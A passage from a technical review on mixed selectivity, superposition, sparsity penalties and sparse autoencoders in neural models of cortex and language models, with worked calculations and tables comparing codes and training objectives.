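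*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a similar trade-off between two models of selectivity. Random nonlinear mixing makes conditions easy to tell apart but generalizes poorly. "Minimal" selectivity, structured around the current task, generalizes well but separates fewer conditions.

A sparsity term in the objective does not produce a compromise by itself. On any input, ten units are active in the first row and only one in the last, so minimizing activity would favour the last row if the network had room for 1,024 units.

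### Spare neurons and scarce neurons

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) equates mixed selectivity with polysemanticity in a footnote. But one of its examples of polysemanticity is a unit that responds to dog noses and metal poles, whereas neuron C responds to two cues that the animal must combine to do the task.

Mixed selectivity also differs from superposition, and in one respect they are opposites. Four variables need only four neurons, but the code with all their conjunctions uses 15 to gain dimensions. Superposition instead represents more features than it has dimensions, for example 15 features with four neurons. Both can produce mixed neurons, and Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that superposition typically does. An experimenter who varies two or three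 things and finds a mixed neuron therefore cannot tell whether the brain area has fewer neurons than features without estimating how many features the whole area represents.

Neuron C looks mixed to an experimenter who describes it in terms of the first cue and the second cue, but "both cues white" is a complete and accurate label. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* includes a similar case among its rival theories. The theory of *decision-variable selectivity* holds that neurons encode quantities the task needs, such as the expected value of an action. Expected value is reward size times probability, so a neuron that encoded it would pass the test for nonlinear mixed selectivity even though it had one meaning.

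A variable can be hard to find even when every unit has a good label. In the second row of the last table, each unit has a short description, such as "red and round", but no unit means "red" alone. Redness appears in 18 units, nine of which are active whenever the input is red, and anyone who wanted to know how the network used colour would have to follow all of them.

### The energy cost of a mixed neuron

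Even with non-negative firing rates, a network can still have units that mix several factors if it adds a baseline to their rates. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, start from the energy that this baseline uses. They measure the energy of a code as the average of the summed squared firing rates.

Take two independent factors, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that carries one of them needs a baseline of 1 to stay non-negative. A neuron that carries (first + second)/√2 needs a baseline of 1.41, because the two factors sometimes reach their lowest values together. So does a neuron that carries their difference. All four neurons vary equally, with a variance of 1/3, so the two codes differ only in their baselines:

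pure: 2 × (1/3 + 1²) = 2.67

turned: 2 × (1/3 + 1.41²) = 4.67

Whittington and colleagues prove the general case for linear codes. They assume that the factors are independent, range from −a to a, and have variance σ². They hold the total variance of the neurons fixed at C, since otherwise the cheapest code would be silence. If Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in neuron j, the lowest possible energy for a given set of weights is

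(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

where the sum covers every neuron and every pair of different factors. The first part is the same for all codes. The second is zero only if no neuron has two non-zero weights, so in the cheapest codes each neuron carries at most one factor. Several neurons may still carry the same one.

The macaque neurons that one feature excites and another suppresses need a raised background firing rate, which is inefficient by this measure. The theorem suggests that something else explains these neurons, such as a shortage of neurons or a nonlinear code.

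In simulations with six independent factors, networks learned single-factor units only when non-negativity was combined with penalties on both activity and weights. Sparsity constraints did not produce the same result, and Whittington and colleagues conclude that units with a lower limit of zero separate factors because they are non-negative, not because they are sparse.

This differs from the earlier calculation, in which a sparsity term undid the 45° turn, because the features there were usually absent. Evenly spread factors are almost never exactly zero. For the two factors above, without baselines, the average summed absolute activity is 1.00 in the pure code and 0.94 in the turned code, so a sparsity penalty would be lower for the turned code. Whether a sparsity term separates features therefore depends on whether the features themselves are sparse. An object's presence in a scene usually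 is, but its position and the direction of the light usually aren't.

A second theorem extends the result to a network that observes only linear mixtures of the factors and must reproduce those mixtures. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published version. The correction adds the assumption that the code is linear. It also gives a counterexample for the nonlinear case, a code that mixes factors, reproduces the data perfectly and uses half the energy of the best linear code. The evidence for nonlinear networks therefore comes only from experiments.

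Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on data that depended nonlinearly on the factors. Only the later layers separated the factors, while the early ones remained mixed. They suggest that a layer can separate factors only once its activity is roughly linear in them. Images depend very nonlinearly on the objects in them, so a deep cortex-like model with these constraints could easily have readable units near the top and mixed units below. The theory also predicts separate neurons only for factors that the network has to read out, not for every concept a person might look for.

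### Combinations that never occur

Independence is a strong assumption, since few things in the world are independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues replaced it with a weaker condition. Three of them had also worked on the earlier theory, and they again assume linear codes, non-negative rates, and an energy cost on activity and weights. They also require perfect reconstruction of the factors and more neurons than factors.

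Let s₁ and s₂ be two factors measured from their averages. Choose the sign of each so that its lowest value is no further from the average than its highest. Neurons in the best code each carry one factor if, for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂,

(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × (average of s₁s₂) > (w₁ × lowest s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest s₂)²

The left side of the inequality reflects the baseline a mixed neuron would need, corrected for any correlation, and the right side reflects the baselines of two pure neurons. If the inequality fails for even one pair of weights, at least some neurons in the best code will mix.

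A lever that moves left or right and forward or back illustrates the condition. Its position in each direction is a factor with the value −1, 0 or 1. The table compares two pure neurons with two neurons on axes turned by 45°. Each neuron has the smallest baseline that keeps its activity non-negative.

| Lever positions | Energy, pure | Energy, turned |
|---|---|---|
| the four diagonal corners, equally often | 4.00 | 6.00 |
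| left, right, forward and back, equally often | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| the second row 99% of the time, corners 1% | 3.01 | 5.01 |

In the second row, the lever moves along only one axis at a time, so the sum of the factors is never below −1. With both weights at 1, the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is 2, so mixing is more efficient even though the two factors are uncorrelated. In the third row, the lever rarely reaches the corners, but the baseline must still cover them, so pure neurons are again more efficient.

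Strong correlation has much less effect. If the lever used only the corners and the two factors matched 99 times out of 100, the condition would still favour pure neurons, because all four combinations would still occur. Dorrell and colleagues show more generally that neurons separate whenever the data include every combination of extreme values.

Rare cases matter so much partly because reconstruction must be perfect. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network trade accuracy against energy, it ignored very improbable points. A real network might therefore treat the third row like the second.

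They also tested the prediction in nonlinear networks. One network received images with a single lit pixel and was trained to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers from the training data made the network's units mix, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlating the answers while keeping their full range caused less mixing than removing the extreme combinations. An image model with a related design showed the same pattern on a dataset with known factors.

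In a cortex-like model trained on natural data, whether each unit means one thing therefore depends on which combinations of properties are missing from the data. If some combinations of two properties never occur, the optimal code may mix those properties, however strongly the objective penalizes activity. Adding the missing combinations to the training data could separate the properties into different units, if those examples were common enough to affect what the model learns.

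The theorem matters less when features are very sparse. Suppose two on-off features each appear independently on one input in a hundred. Two pure neurons use an average energy of 0.0200, and a single neuron that adds the features uses 0.0202, so separating them saves only 1 per cent. The theorem assumes that neurons are plentiful, so it does not predict what happens when features outnumber them, but such a small saving would do little to favour using a second neuron when neurons are scarce.

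### Rewards, grid cells and missing variables

The theory of joint range also offers an explanation for two experiments on *grid cells*, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. In the first, rewards distorted the grid pattern, so the cells carried both position and reward, while in the second, rewards rotated the pattern and the cells still carried only position. Dorrell and colleagues argue that the results differed because the second experiment allowed every combination of position and reward, and the first did not. Whittington and colleagues had pointed out that position and reward were more closely tied in the first experiment, but Dorrell and colleagues object that they were not independent in the second either.

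Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to report their position and their displacement from a reward, and varied the share of rooms with fixed reward locations. The networks encoded the two variables in separate units until every room had fixed rewards, and then individual units encoded both. This agrees with both experiments, but the theory came after the experimental results, and Dorrell and colleagues say it still needs experimental tests.

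Their networks also show how an experimenter can mistake a pure neuron for a mixed one. In one simulation, an agent tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded the position of one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the units for the third responded to the positions of both, because of the correlation. Those units would seem mixed only because the experimenter's list of variables was incomplete, as with the unit that tracks the entropy of a gas.

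### Sparse autoencoders on models of brain activity

If neurons in a brain area hold features in superposition, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might separate them as it does in a language model. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on simulated neural activity. They first showed that two brains or networks can represent identical features but score as dissimilar on standard measures because they compress those features differently. With 1,000 features compressed at random into 100 neurons in each system, their formula gives an expected similarity of only about 0.09, where 1 means identical. An SAE without access to the true features recovered part of the lost similarity. The simulation made it possible to check the result against the true features, which are never available in a recording.

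In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) studied POYO+, a transformer trained on recorded activity from the visual cortex of 256 mice to predict what a mouse saw and how it behaved. They fitted an SAE with 192 units to the 64 numbers that the model computes just before its predictions. The SAE keeps only the most active units for each input (20 in the version that reconstructed best). They then placed the SAE inside the model and examined how it handled gratings that drifted in eight directions at five speeds of flicker.

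With the SAE, the model's accuracy in identifying direction and flicker speed fell from about 45 per cent but stayed above 40 per cent. The SAE units were more selective than the original ones. The median SAE unit was active for 40 per cent of the combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90 per cent for the original units. Most SAE units were still not selective enough to be called monosemantic. Freeman and colleagues based these response maps on the model's predictions, which were often wrong, rather than on the actual stimuli.

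Their stronger evidence comes from switching units off. Switching off the units tuned to one direction made the model much worse at identifying that direction but had little effect on identifying the others. The SAE also had units associated with two types of inhibitory neuron, called SST and VIP, although nobody had trained POYO+ to tell cell types apart. Switching off the SST units reduced the accuracy of a classifier for SST from 73 to 56 per cent and left VIP accuracy about the same. On the scale of Shi and colleagues, such a selective change supports a stronger claim than a label alone. But it concerns how POYO+ uses the features, and the mouse cortex may use different ones.

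Some of the SAE units other than the SST units carried information about both cell types. Freeman and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty on overlap between features.

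## Superposition and the first attempts to train it away, 2022 to 2023

The theories that predict one variable per neuron assume that neurons are plentiful. In September 2022 Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, studied what happens when neurons are scarce, using networks small enough to show exactly which features share a unit. Anthropic was also trying to build language models in which features would not share units. By October 2023 its researchers had concluded that sparse activity could not achieve this in a language model. Their argument depends on the loss function, and it is much weaker for a model that predicts its input under squared error, as many cortex-like models do.

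### Toy networks with more features than dimensions

The toy network receives a list x of n features, compresses it into m numbers, and tries to restore the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, and the network uses the same directions to write features into h and to read them out. A feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance:

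L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it keeps depends on how often the features are absent. If they are always present, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each is absent 80 per cent of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it keeps all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. A linear version, without the ReLU, never keeps more features than it has dimensions.

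The linear network's loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum covers pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second, the interference, rises whenever two directions overlap, and it always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. The ReLU makes some of the interference free. If only one feature is active and its direction points partly away from another's, the other's readout is negative and becomes zero.

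Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three features in a plane, at 120° to one another. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two read out as −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is the same as for an empty input. The rarer the features are, the less often they are active together. With 20 independent features, each present 30 per cent of the time, under 1 per cent of inputs contain exactly one feature. If each is present 1 per cent of the time, 91 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one.

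How well the features can be recovered from the unit whose activity is A minus B depends heavily on the readout. A ReLU readout fails only when both features are present. If each is present with probability p, the squared error per feature is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. A linear readout never explains more than half, because the other feature contributes half of the variance in the unit's activity.

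| Probability of each feature | Error, both in the unit | Error, A only | Variance explained, ReLU | Variance explained, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 89% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 99% | 50% |

The limit of one half applies to this shared unit. If the unit carried only A, a linear readout would recover all of A and none of B. An experimenter who fits only a linear readout to the shared unit could therefore conclude that the network barely represents either feature, even though the next layer can read both almost perfectly.

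The hidden layer h in these networks has no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to it to study individual units. They then trained 40 hidden units to compute the absolute values of 100 features.

| Inputs on which each feature is present | Hidden units |
|---|---|
| 100% | one feature each |
| 30% | one feature each |
| 10% | a few slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | a small number highly polysemantic, for unimportant features |
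| 1% | more of them polysemantic |
| 0.1% | all highly polysemantic |

At the intermediate levels, the most important features each tended to have their own unit. Many other units had one main feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Strong activity in such a unit nearly always indicated the main feature, while weak activity could indicate any of them. An observer who looked only at the inputs that activated the unit most would therefore call it monosemantic.

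### Sharing in wider layers

Widening a layer does not necessarily reduce superposition. In toy networks with far more features than dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features represented, so each feature still had the same fraction of a dimension.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove a related result about how much squared error a network can remove when it replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as a cube. If the network has d dimensions and each feature is present with probability p, the most it can remove without overlapping directions is proportional to pd. If a network with a cube has more than d³ features, their directions overlap, and p is above about 1/d³, the most it can remove is at least a constant times p^(1/3)·d and at most a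 constant times d. The upper limit also assumes that feature strengths follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. Ignoring the constants, which the proof leaves open, the network can remove roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much error with overlap as without it when p = 0.001.

The proportional advantage of superposition does not depend on d, so widening a layer does not reduce it as long as features still vastly outnumber the layer's dimensions.

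The next layer can read features in superposition with a simple readout. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) considers features that are either on or off, and a ReLU readout that has to identify exactly which are on. In a layer with d dimensions and n features, if the feature directions are well spread and the active features are random, the number of active features the readout can handle grows like d/log n. If the readout must be right for every combination of active features, the number grows only like √d, which is 100 for a layer with 10,000 dimensions. Separating the features would do little for a network that rarely has more of them active than this.

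Some features share dimensions because they are related, not because the network lacks space. *Spectral Superposition* (2026), by Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, distinguishes "incidental" interference, in which unrelated features are packed together, from "structural" interference, as when a network places the days of the week in a common subspace that represents their cyclic order. Giving each day a separate unit would make the units easier to label, but researchers would then have to find the order in the connections between units.

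### Sparse features and sparse activity

Sparse features thus encourage the sharing that sparse activity is meant to prevent. Kurtosis has been used to measure both kinds of sparsity. Field took high kurtosis as the sign of a good sparse code. Shi and colleagues report that in a toy model Scherlis and colleagues analysed in 2022, features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. A feature that is nonzero with a small probability p, and Gaussian when it is nonzero, has a kurtosis of 3/p, or 30 if it appears on one input in ten.

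According to Elhage and colleagues, a penalty of λ times the summed absolute activity of the hidden layer easily removes superposition from their toy networks but raises their loss. They interpret the penalty as dropping features below a certain importance.

For example, suppose the unit that carries A minus B represents each feature either at full strength or not at all, both features are rare, and A has importance 1 and B has importance 0.2. Each time B appears, ignoring it adds 0.2 to the loss in squared error, and representing it adds a penalty of λ. Setting λ to 0.5 therefore removes B and keeps A, so the unit means one thing only because the network has lost B. A spare unit would not bring B back, since activity there adds the same penalty. If A and B both have importance 1, a penalty below 1 leaves both in the unit and a penalty above 1 removes both, so no setting separates them.

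Elhage and colleagues also trained the toy networks on inputs altered to cause errors, because interference between features makes networks more vulnerable to such alterations. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required alterations as large as 80 per cent of the input's size, measured by vector length.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) predicted that a language model without superposition would perform much worse than an ordinary one with the same number of units. Language models know about people who come up less than once in a million words, and the rarer the features are, the more of them a unit can hold. In practice, though, the limit is computation, and the number of units matters mainly because each one normally uses computation on every input. If a network spent computation only on its active units, it could split a polysemantic unit into several dedicated ones without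 using any more computation. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by running only a few blocks of units on each input. In this argument, sparse activity has a better role than it has under a penalty, because the computation it saves could be used to run the additional units that the features need.

### Softmax linear units

Three months before the toy-model paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had changed the units of full language models to discourage features from spreading over several units. Their activation function, SoLU, is

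SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is the *softmax*, which rises steeply with a unit's input and sums to 1 across the layer. A layer with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) has outputs of about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the same total squared input is spread evenly, as (2, 2, 2, 2), each output is only 0.5. A feature therefore keeps almost all its strength on one unit but only a quarter of it when spread evenly over four. Strong units also suppress weak ones, much as in the locally competitive algorithm, though here the suppression does not depend on what the units represent.

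Some of the authors then judged neurons without knowing which model each came from. They looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron and had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activity. At each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons seemed readable, compared with about 35 per cent of the ordinary ones.

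In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 42 per cent with SoLU and 33 per cent without, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be chance. The fall from 60 per cent in the smaller SoLU models to 42 per cent in the largest is harder to attribute to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the neurons of a larger model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize, or that some effect of depth or training weakens SoLU. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

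SoLU alone also reduced performance to that of ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding *layer normalization* after SoLU, which rescales the activity of the whole layer to a standard spread, removed almost all of this loss. The resulting models performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

But the normalization also undoes much of what SoLU was meant to do. It gives the same result for activities of (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) as for (2, 1, 0, 0), so a feature that SoLU has suppressed across many units regains its strength when nothing stronger is present. The denominator of the softmax cancels out, so the rest of the network computes exactly what it would if each unit multiplied its input by the exponential of that input, with no competition between units. The competition affects only the activities that an observer reads before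 the normalization.

Elhage and colleagues found signs that the models used this route. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand inputs to a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activity was much more often unrelated to those words after the normalization than before it. The sorting was not blind, so it was open to bias, but the group thought the effect was too large for bias to explain. They also took the recovery in performance as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence that language models use superposition.

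A 16-layer model with the normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the SoLU model and the ordinary one, so SoLU does not account for all of the improvement. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure. It covers only strong activity, so a unit in the toy networks with one main feature and several weaker ones would pass. This is a particular problem for SoLU, which was designed to make strong activity cleaner.

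### Polysemantic units without superposition

By October 2023 Anthropic's researchers had tried several ways of training language models to have sparse activity. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they even trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, because units that are never active together cannot form overlapping combinations, but the units were still polysemantic.

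They explain why using an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present on each input, all four are equally common, and each predicts a different next token (a word or piece of a word). Language models train on *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct token). If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

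Bricken and colleagues stop at four features, but the calculation is easy to extend. For n equally common, exclusive features and a neuron that fires for k of them, the loss is

(k ln k + (n − k) ln(n − k)) / n

which is lowest at k = n/2. The more features there are, the more of them the neuron should carry.

The same holds with many units. Suppose there are 1,000 such features and 100 units, and exactly one unit is active on each input. If every unit carries ten features, the loss is ln 10, or 2.30. If 99 units carry one feature each and the last carries the remaining 901, the loss is 6.13. Training would therefore strongly favour the first network, even though almost all the units in the second are readable. Adding units would reduce the number of features in each, provided that the number of useful features did not grow as fast. With 1,000 units, each of the 1,000 features could have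 its own.

A sparsity penalty cannot change this outcome, because exactly one unit is active whatever the units represent. The penalty does affect a single neuron that can also stay silent. If each firing adds λ to the loss, the loss is lowest when the neuron fires on about 1/(1 + e^λ) of inputs. For λ = 3 that is 4.7 per cent, or about 47 features that each appear on one input in a thousand. The penalty sets how often the neuron fires, much like SAILnet's target rate, and the neuron comes to respond to enough rare features to reach that frequency.

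These neurons are simpler than real ones, which have graded activity. A graded neuron could signal A, B, C and D by four different strengths, and a softmax readout could tell them apart, so training would favor putting several features on one neuron even more. But real features also occur together, which makes sharing a neuron more harmful. Bricken and colleagues describe their trained models but give no figures, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Later language models trained to be sparse provide a better test.

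### Squared error and unequal frequencies

Bricken and colleagues limit their conclusion to cross-entropy loss. Under squared error, they say, polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may have the same loss, and sometimes the monosemantic one has less. Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem because they reconstruct activity under squared error.

The extended example shows how exact the tie can be. Suppose that the model has to reproduce the list of features, with a 1 for the one that is present and 0 for the rest. When the neuron fires for k features, the best prediction is 1/k for each of them, and the squared error is 1 − 1/k. When it is silent, the error is 1 − 1/(n − k). The average over all inputs is

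(k/n)(1 − 1/k) + ((n − k)/n)(1 − 1/(n − k)) = (n − 2)/n

for every k from 1 to n − 1. With 100 units of which one is active, and 1,000 features, the error is 0.9 however the features are divided among the units, as long as each unit has at least one. A model that predicts its input under squared error is then indifferent between readable units and mixed ones. It escapes the pressure that cross-entropy puts on a language model, but it has no preference for single features either.

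Equal frequencies are a special case. The next table compares four equally common features with four that appear on 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of inputs, and includes the best choice in every column.

| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy, equal | Squared error, equal | Cross-entropy, unequal | Squared error, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
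| A and C | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| A and D | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

With unequal frequencies, squared error is lowest when the neuron represents A alone. Cross-entropy is slightly lower when the neuron combines A with D, because it then fires on exactly half of the inputs. In general, the neuron lowers the cross-entropy by the amount of information in its on-off signal, which is greatest when it is on half the time. A feature present on half of all inputs would get its own neuron under cross-entropy too, but few features are that common.

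Squared error also depends on how similar the features look. In the examples above, every pair is equally different. If the patterns for A and B are more alike, the error is lowest when one unit carries both. For example, if all features are equally frequent and the squared distance between A and B is a quarter of the usual, the error is 0.31 when A and B share a unit and at least 0.38 otherwise. In a model of images, such a unit might mean "furry animal" where an observer expected separate units for cats and dogs. The unit would still have a single meaning, though a coarser one, which is better than a unit for dogs and car doors. With cross-entropy, there is no such reason to group related features when each predicts its own token.

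### Units that share by accident

When two solutions are equally good, the course of training determines which one a model reaches. In 2022 Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger worked on training toy models to reach monosemantic solutions. Jermyn was later a core author on the paper that concluded sparse activity was insufficient for language models, so some of the pessimism about full models came from someone who had tried training toy models this way.

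Without such guidance, features can end up sharing units even when a network has at least as many units as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that random starting weights can lead several features towards the same unit, and that a sparsity penalty or noise in the units can keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this in simplified networks and also observed it in trained ones.

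A rough calculation suggests that such accidents could be common. If 1,000 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 units, any given feature has a 63 per cent chance of sharing its unit. With 10,000 units, the chance is still almost 10 per cent. This chance depends on the ratio of units to features, so it stays about the same when both grow in proportion.

A sparsity penalty can also trap features that came to share a unit by chance, as in the unit that carries A minus B. Suppose a second unit is free. Without a penalty, gradually turning B's direction from the first unit to the second lowers the loss at every step, though only slightly if the features are rare. With a penalty on absolute activity, B is penalized more halfway through the turn, when it activates both units at 0.71, for a total of 1.41, compared with 1 at either end. Because training follows the loss downhill, the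 same penalty that concentrates each feature on one unit keeps B from moving to the free one.

A model with non-negative firing rates could not represent B as negative activity without a baseline, so this trap is less likely in a cortex-like model. Starting with more units than features would leave fewer features sharing a unit, but features that already share one might not move to units added after training has settled.

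## Sparse autoencoders as dictionary learning after training, 2015 to 2026

After concluding that sparse activity would not make a language model's own units readable, Bricken and colleagues trained an ordinary model and then fitted a sparse dictionary to its activity. Other researchers had been extending sparse coding from images to language for several years. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues turned ordinary word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, into longer lists that were mostly zeros. Arora and colleagues (2018) treated the vector of an ambiguous word as a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, and used sparse coding to separate them.

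Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun (2021) then fitted a dictionary to the internal activity of a transformer language model. Olshausen had also co-developed the 1996 model. The four looked up the tokens that most activated each dictionary element and inspected them by hand, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). In December 2022, Sharkey and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data with known features. When Heap and colleagues repeated this kind of test, the SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, provided that they had enough elements and the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small language model.

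### The objectives of 1996 and 2023

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could explain. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers recorded the activity of all the neurons on 8 billion tokens and fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements to the recordings. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 elements, eight for every neuron.

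If x is the list of 512 activities, the SAE computes

aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

Here wᵢ is the list of weights that unit i applies to the input, b is a constant pattern that the SAE subtracts from the input and adds back to the output, and cᵢ shifts the unit's threshold. The remaining terms also appear in Olshausen and Field's model.

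| | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | patches of 256 pixels | activity of 512 neurons |
| Training examples | about 400,000 | 8 billion |
| Elements | 192 | 4,096 |
| Error | squared | squared |
| Penalty on activity | one of three costs, including absolute value | absolute value |
| Sign of activity | positive or negative | zero or positive |
| Length of elements | adjusted to equalize the variance of activities | fixed at 1 |
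| Inference | minimizes the objective again for every patch | one pass through the encoder |

Researchers scaled up the method quickly in 2024. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted 16 million elements to GPT-4 with a "TopK" SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activities on each input instead of penalizing activity. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic fitted up to 33.5 million elements to Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of those elements responded to deception or to security flaws in code, and forcing them on changed the model's output to match. Shi and colleagues point out that these were selected successes. Templeton and colleagues expected that they were still orders of magnitude short of a full inventory.

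### The cost of a single pass

An encoder that processes the input in a single pass cannot always find the right code, even with the right dictionary. In the earlier example, three features lie in a plane, with directions 120° apart. Suppose at most two are present at a time, and each unit projects the input onto its own feature's direction, with no bias.

| Features present, at strength 1 | Correct activities | Encoder's output |
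|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

Iterative inference would find the correct activities in every row, because only one combination of at most two features produces each input. Changing the encoder's weights doesn't solve the problem. For unit 1 to output 1 in all three rows, adding feature 2 or feature 3 must leave its input unchanged. The directions of features 2 and 3 span the plane, so only weights of zero meet this requirement. A unit with zero weights cannot detect feature 1.

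O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that, in general, an encoder of this form must fall short of the best inference when inputs can contain two or more features and the network has compressed them into fewer dimensions. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that the features can be recovered. On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time, encoders with an extra hidden layer predicted the true activities consistently better than the SAE's encoder did. On GPT-2, more elaborate encoders produced features about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs, so the shortfall seems to affect the accuracy of the activities more than what the elements mean.

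Bricken and colleagues tried several iterative methods but dropped them, partly because SAEs cope better with billions of examples. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model cannot extract from its own activity. An SAE's encoder works much like a layer of the model, so it has roughly the same limits. This is a reasonable defence of using the SAE as a guide to what the next layer can use. Because of those limits, though, a silent SAE unit is weak evidence that its feature is absent.

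The gap comes from the encoder, not from fitting the dictionary after training. A cortex-like model would have the same gap if it computed its units' activity in a single pass, but not if the units settled by competition.

### Conditions for recovering the true features

A dictionary can reconstruct its data well without containing the features that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated inputs from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each input. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of dictionary elements and active units, and counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between it and some dictionary element was above 0.8 (1 means the same direction).

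When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three kinds of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only three out of 3,200. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four then explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Squared error gives little weight to rare features, and the same would be true in a cortex-like model.

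Proofs of recovery therefore need assumptions about the data. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that every recording is a non-negative sum of a few features from a fixed list. Their training method adjusts each unit's bias to control how often the unit is active, much as Földiák's network and SAILnet adjust thresholds. They prove that the method finds all the features if the data meet further conditions. Nobody can check such conditions directly in a real network, because its features are unknown.

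Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, avoids the problem by asking which features can have their own elements in an optimal dictionary, however the data arose. For two features A and B, measure B's activity from its average and scale it so that its lowest value is −1. Then collect the values it takes while A is off. The dictionary can be optimal only if

−cos θ

lies between the smallest and largest of these values, where θ is the angle between the two elements. The same must hold with A and B exchanged. Suppose that B is either on or off, and is on for one input in ten. Its scaled values are then −1 and 9.

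| Relation between A and B | B's values while A is off | Angles that pass |
|---|---|---|
| independent | −1 and 9 | any |
| never present together | −1 and 9 | any |
| B present only with A | −1 | only 0°, which makes the elements identical |

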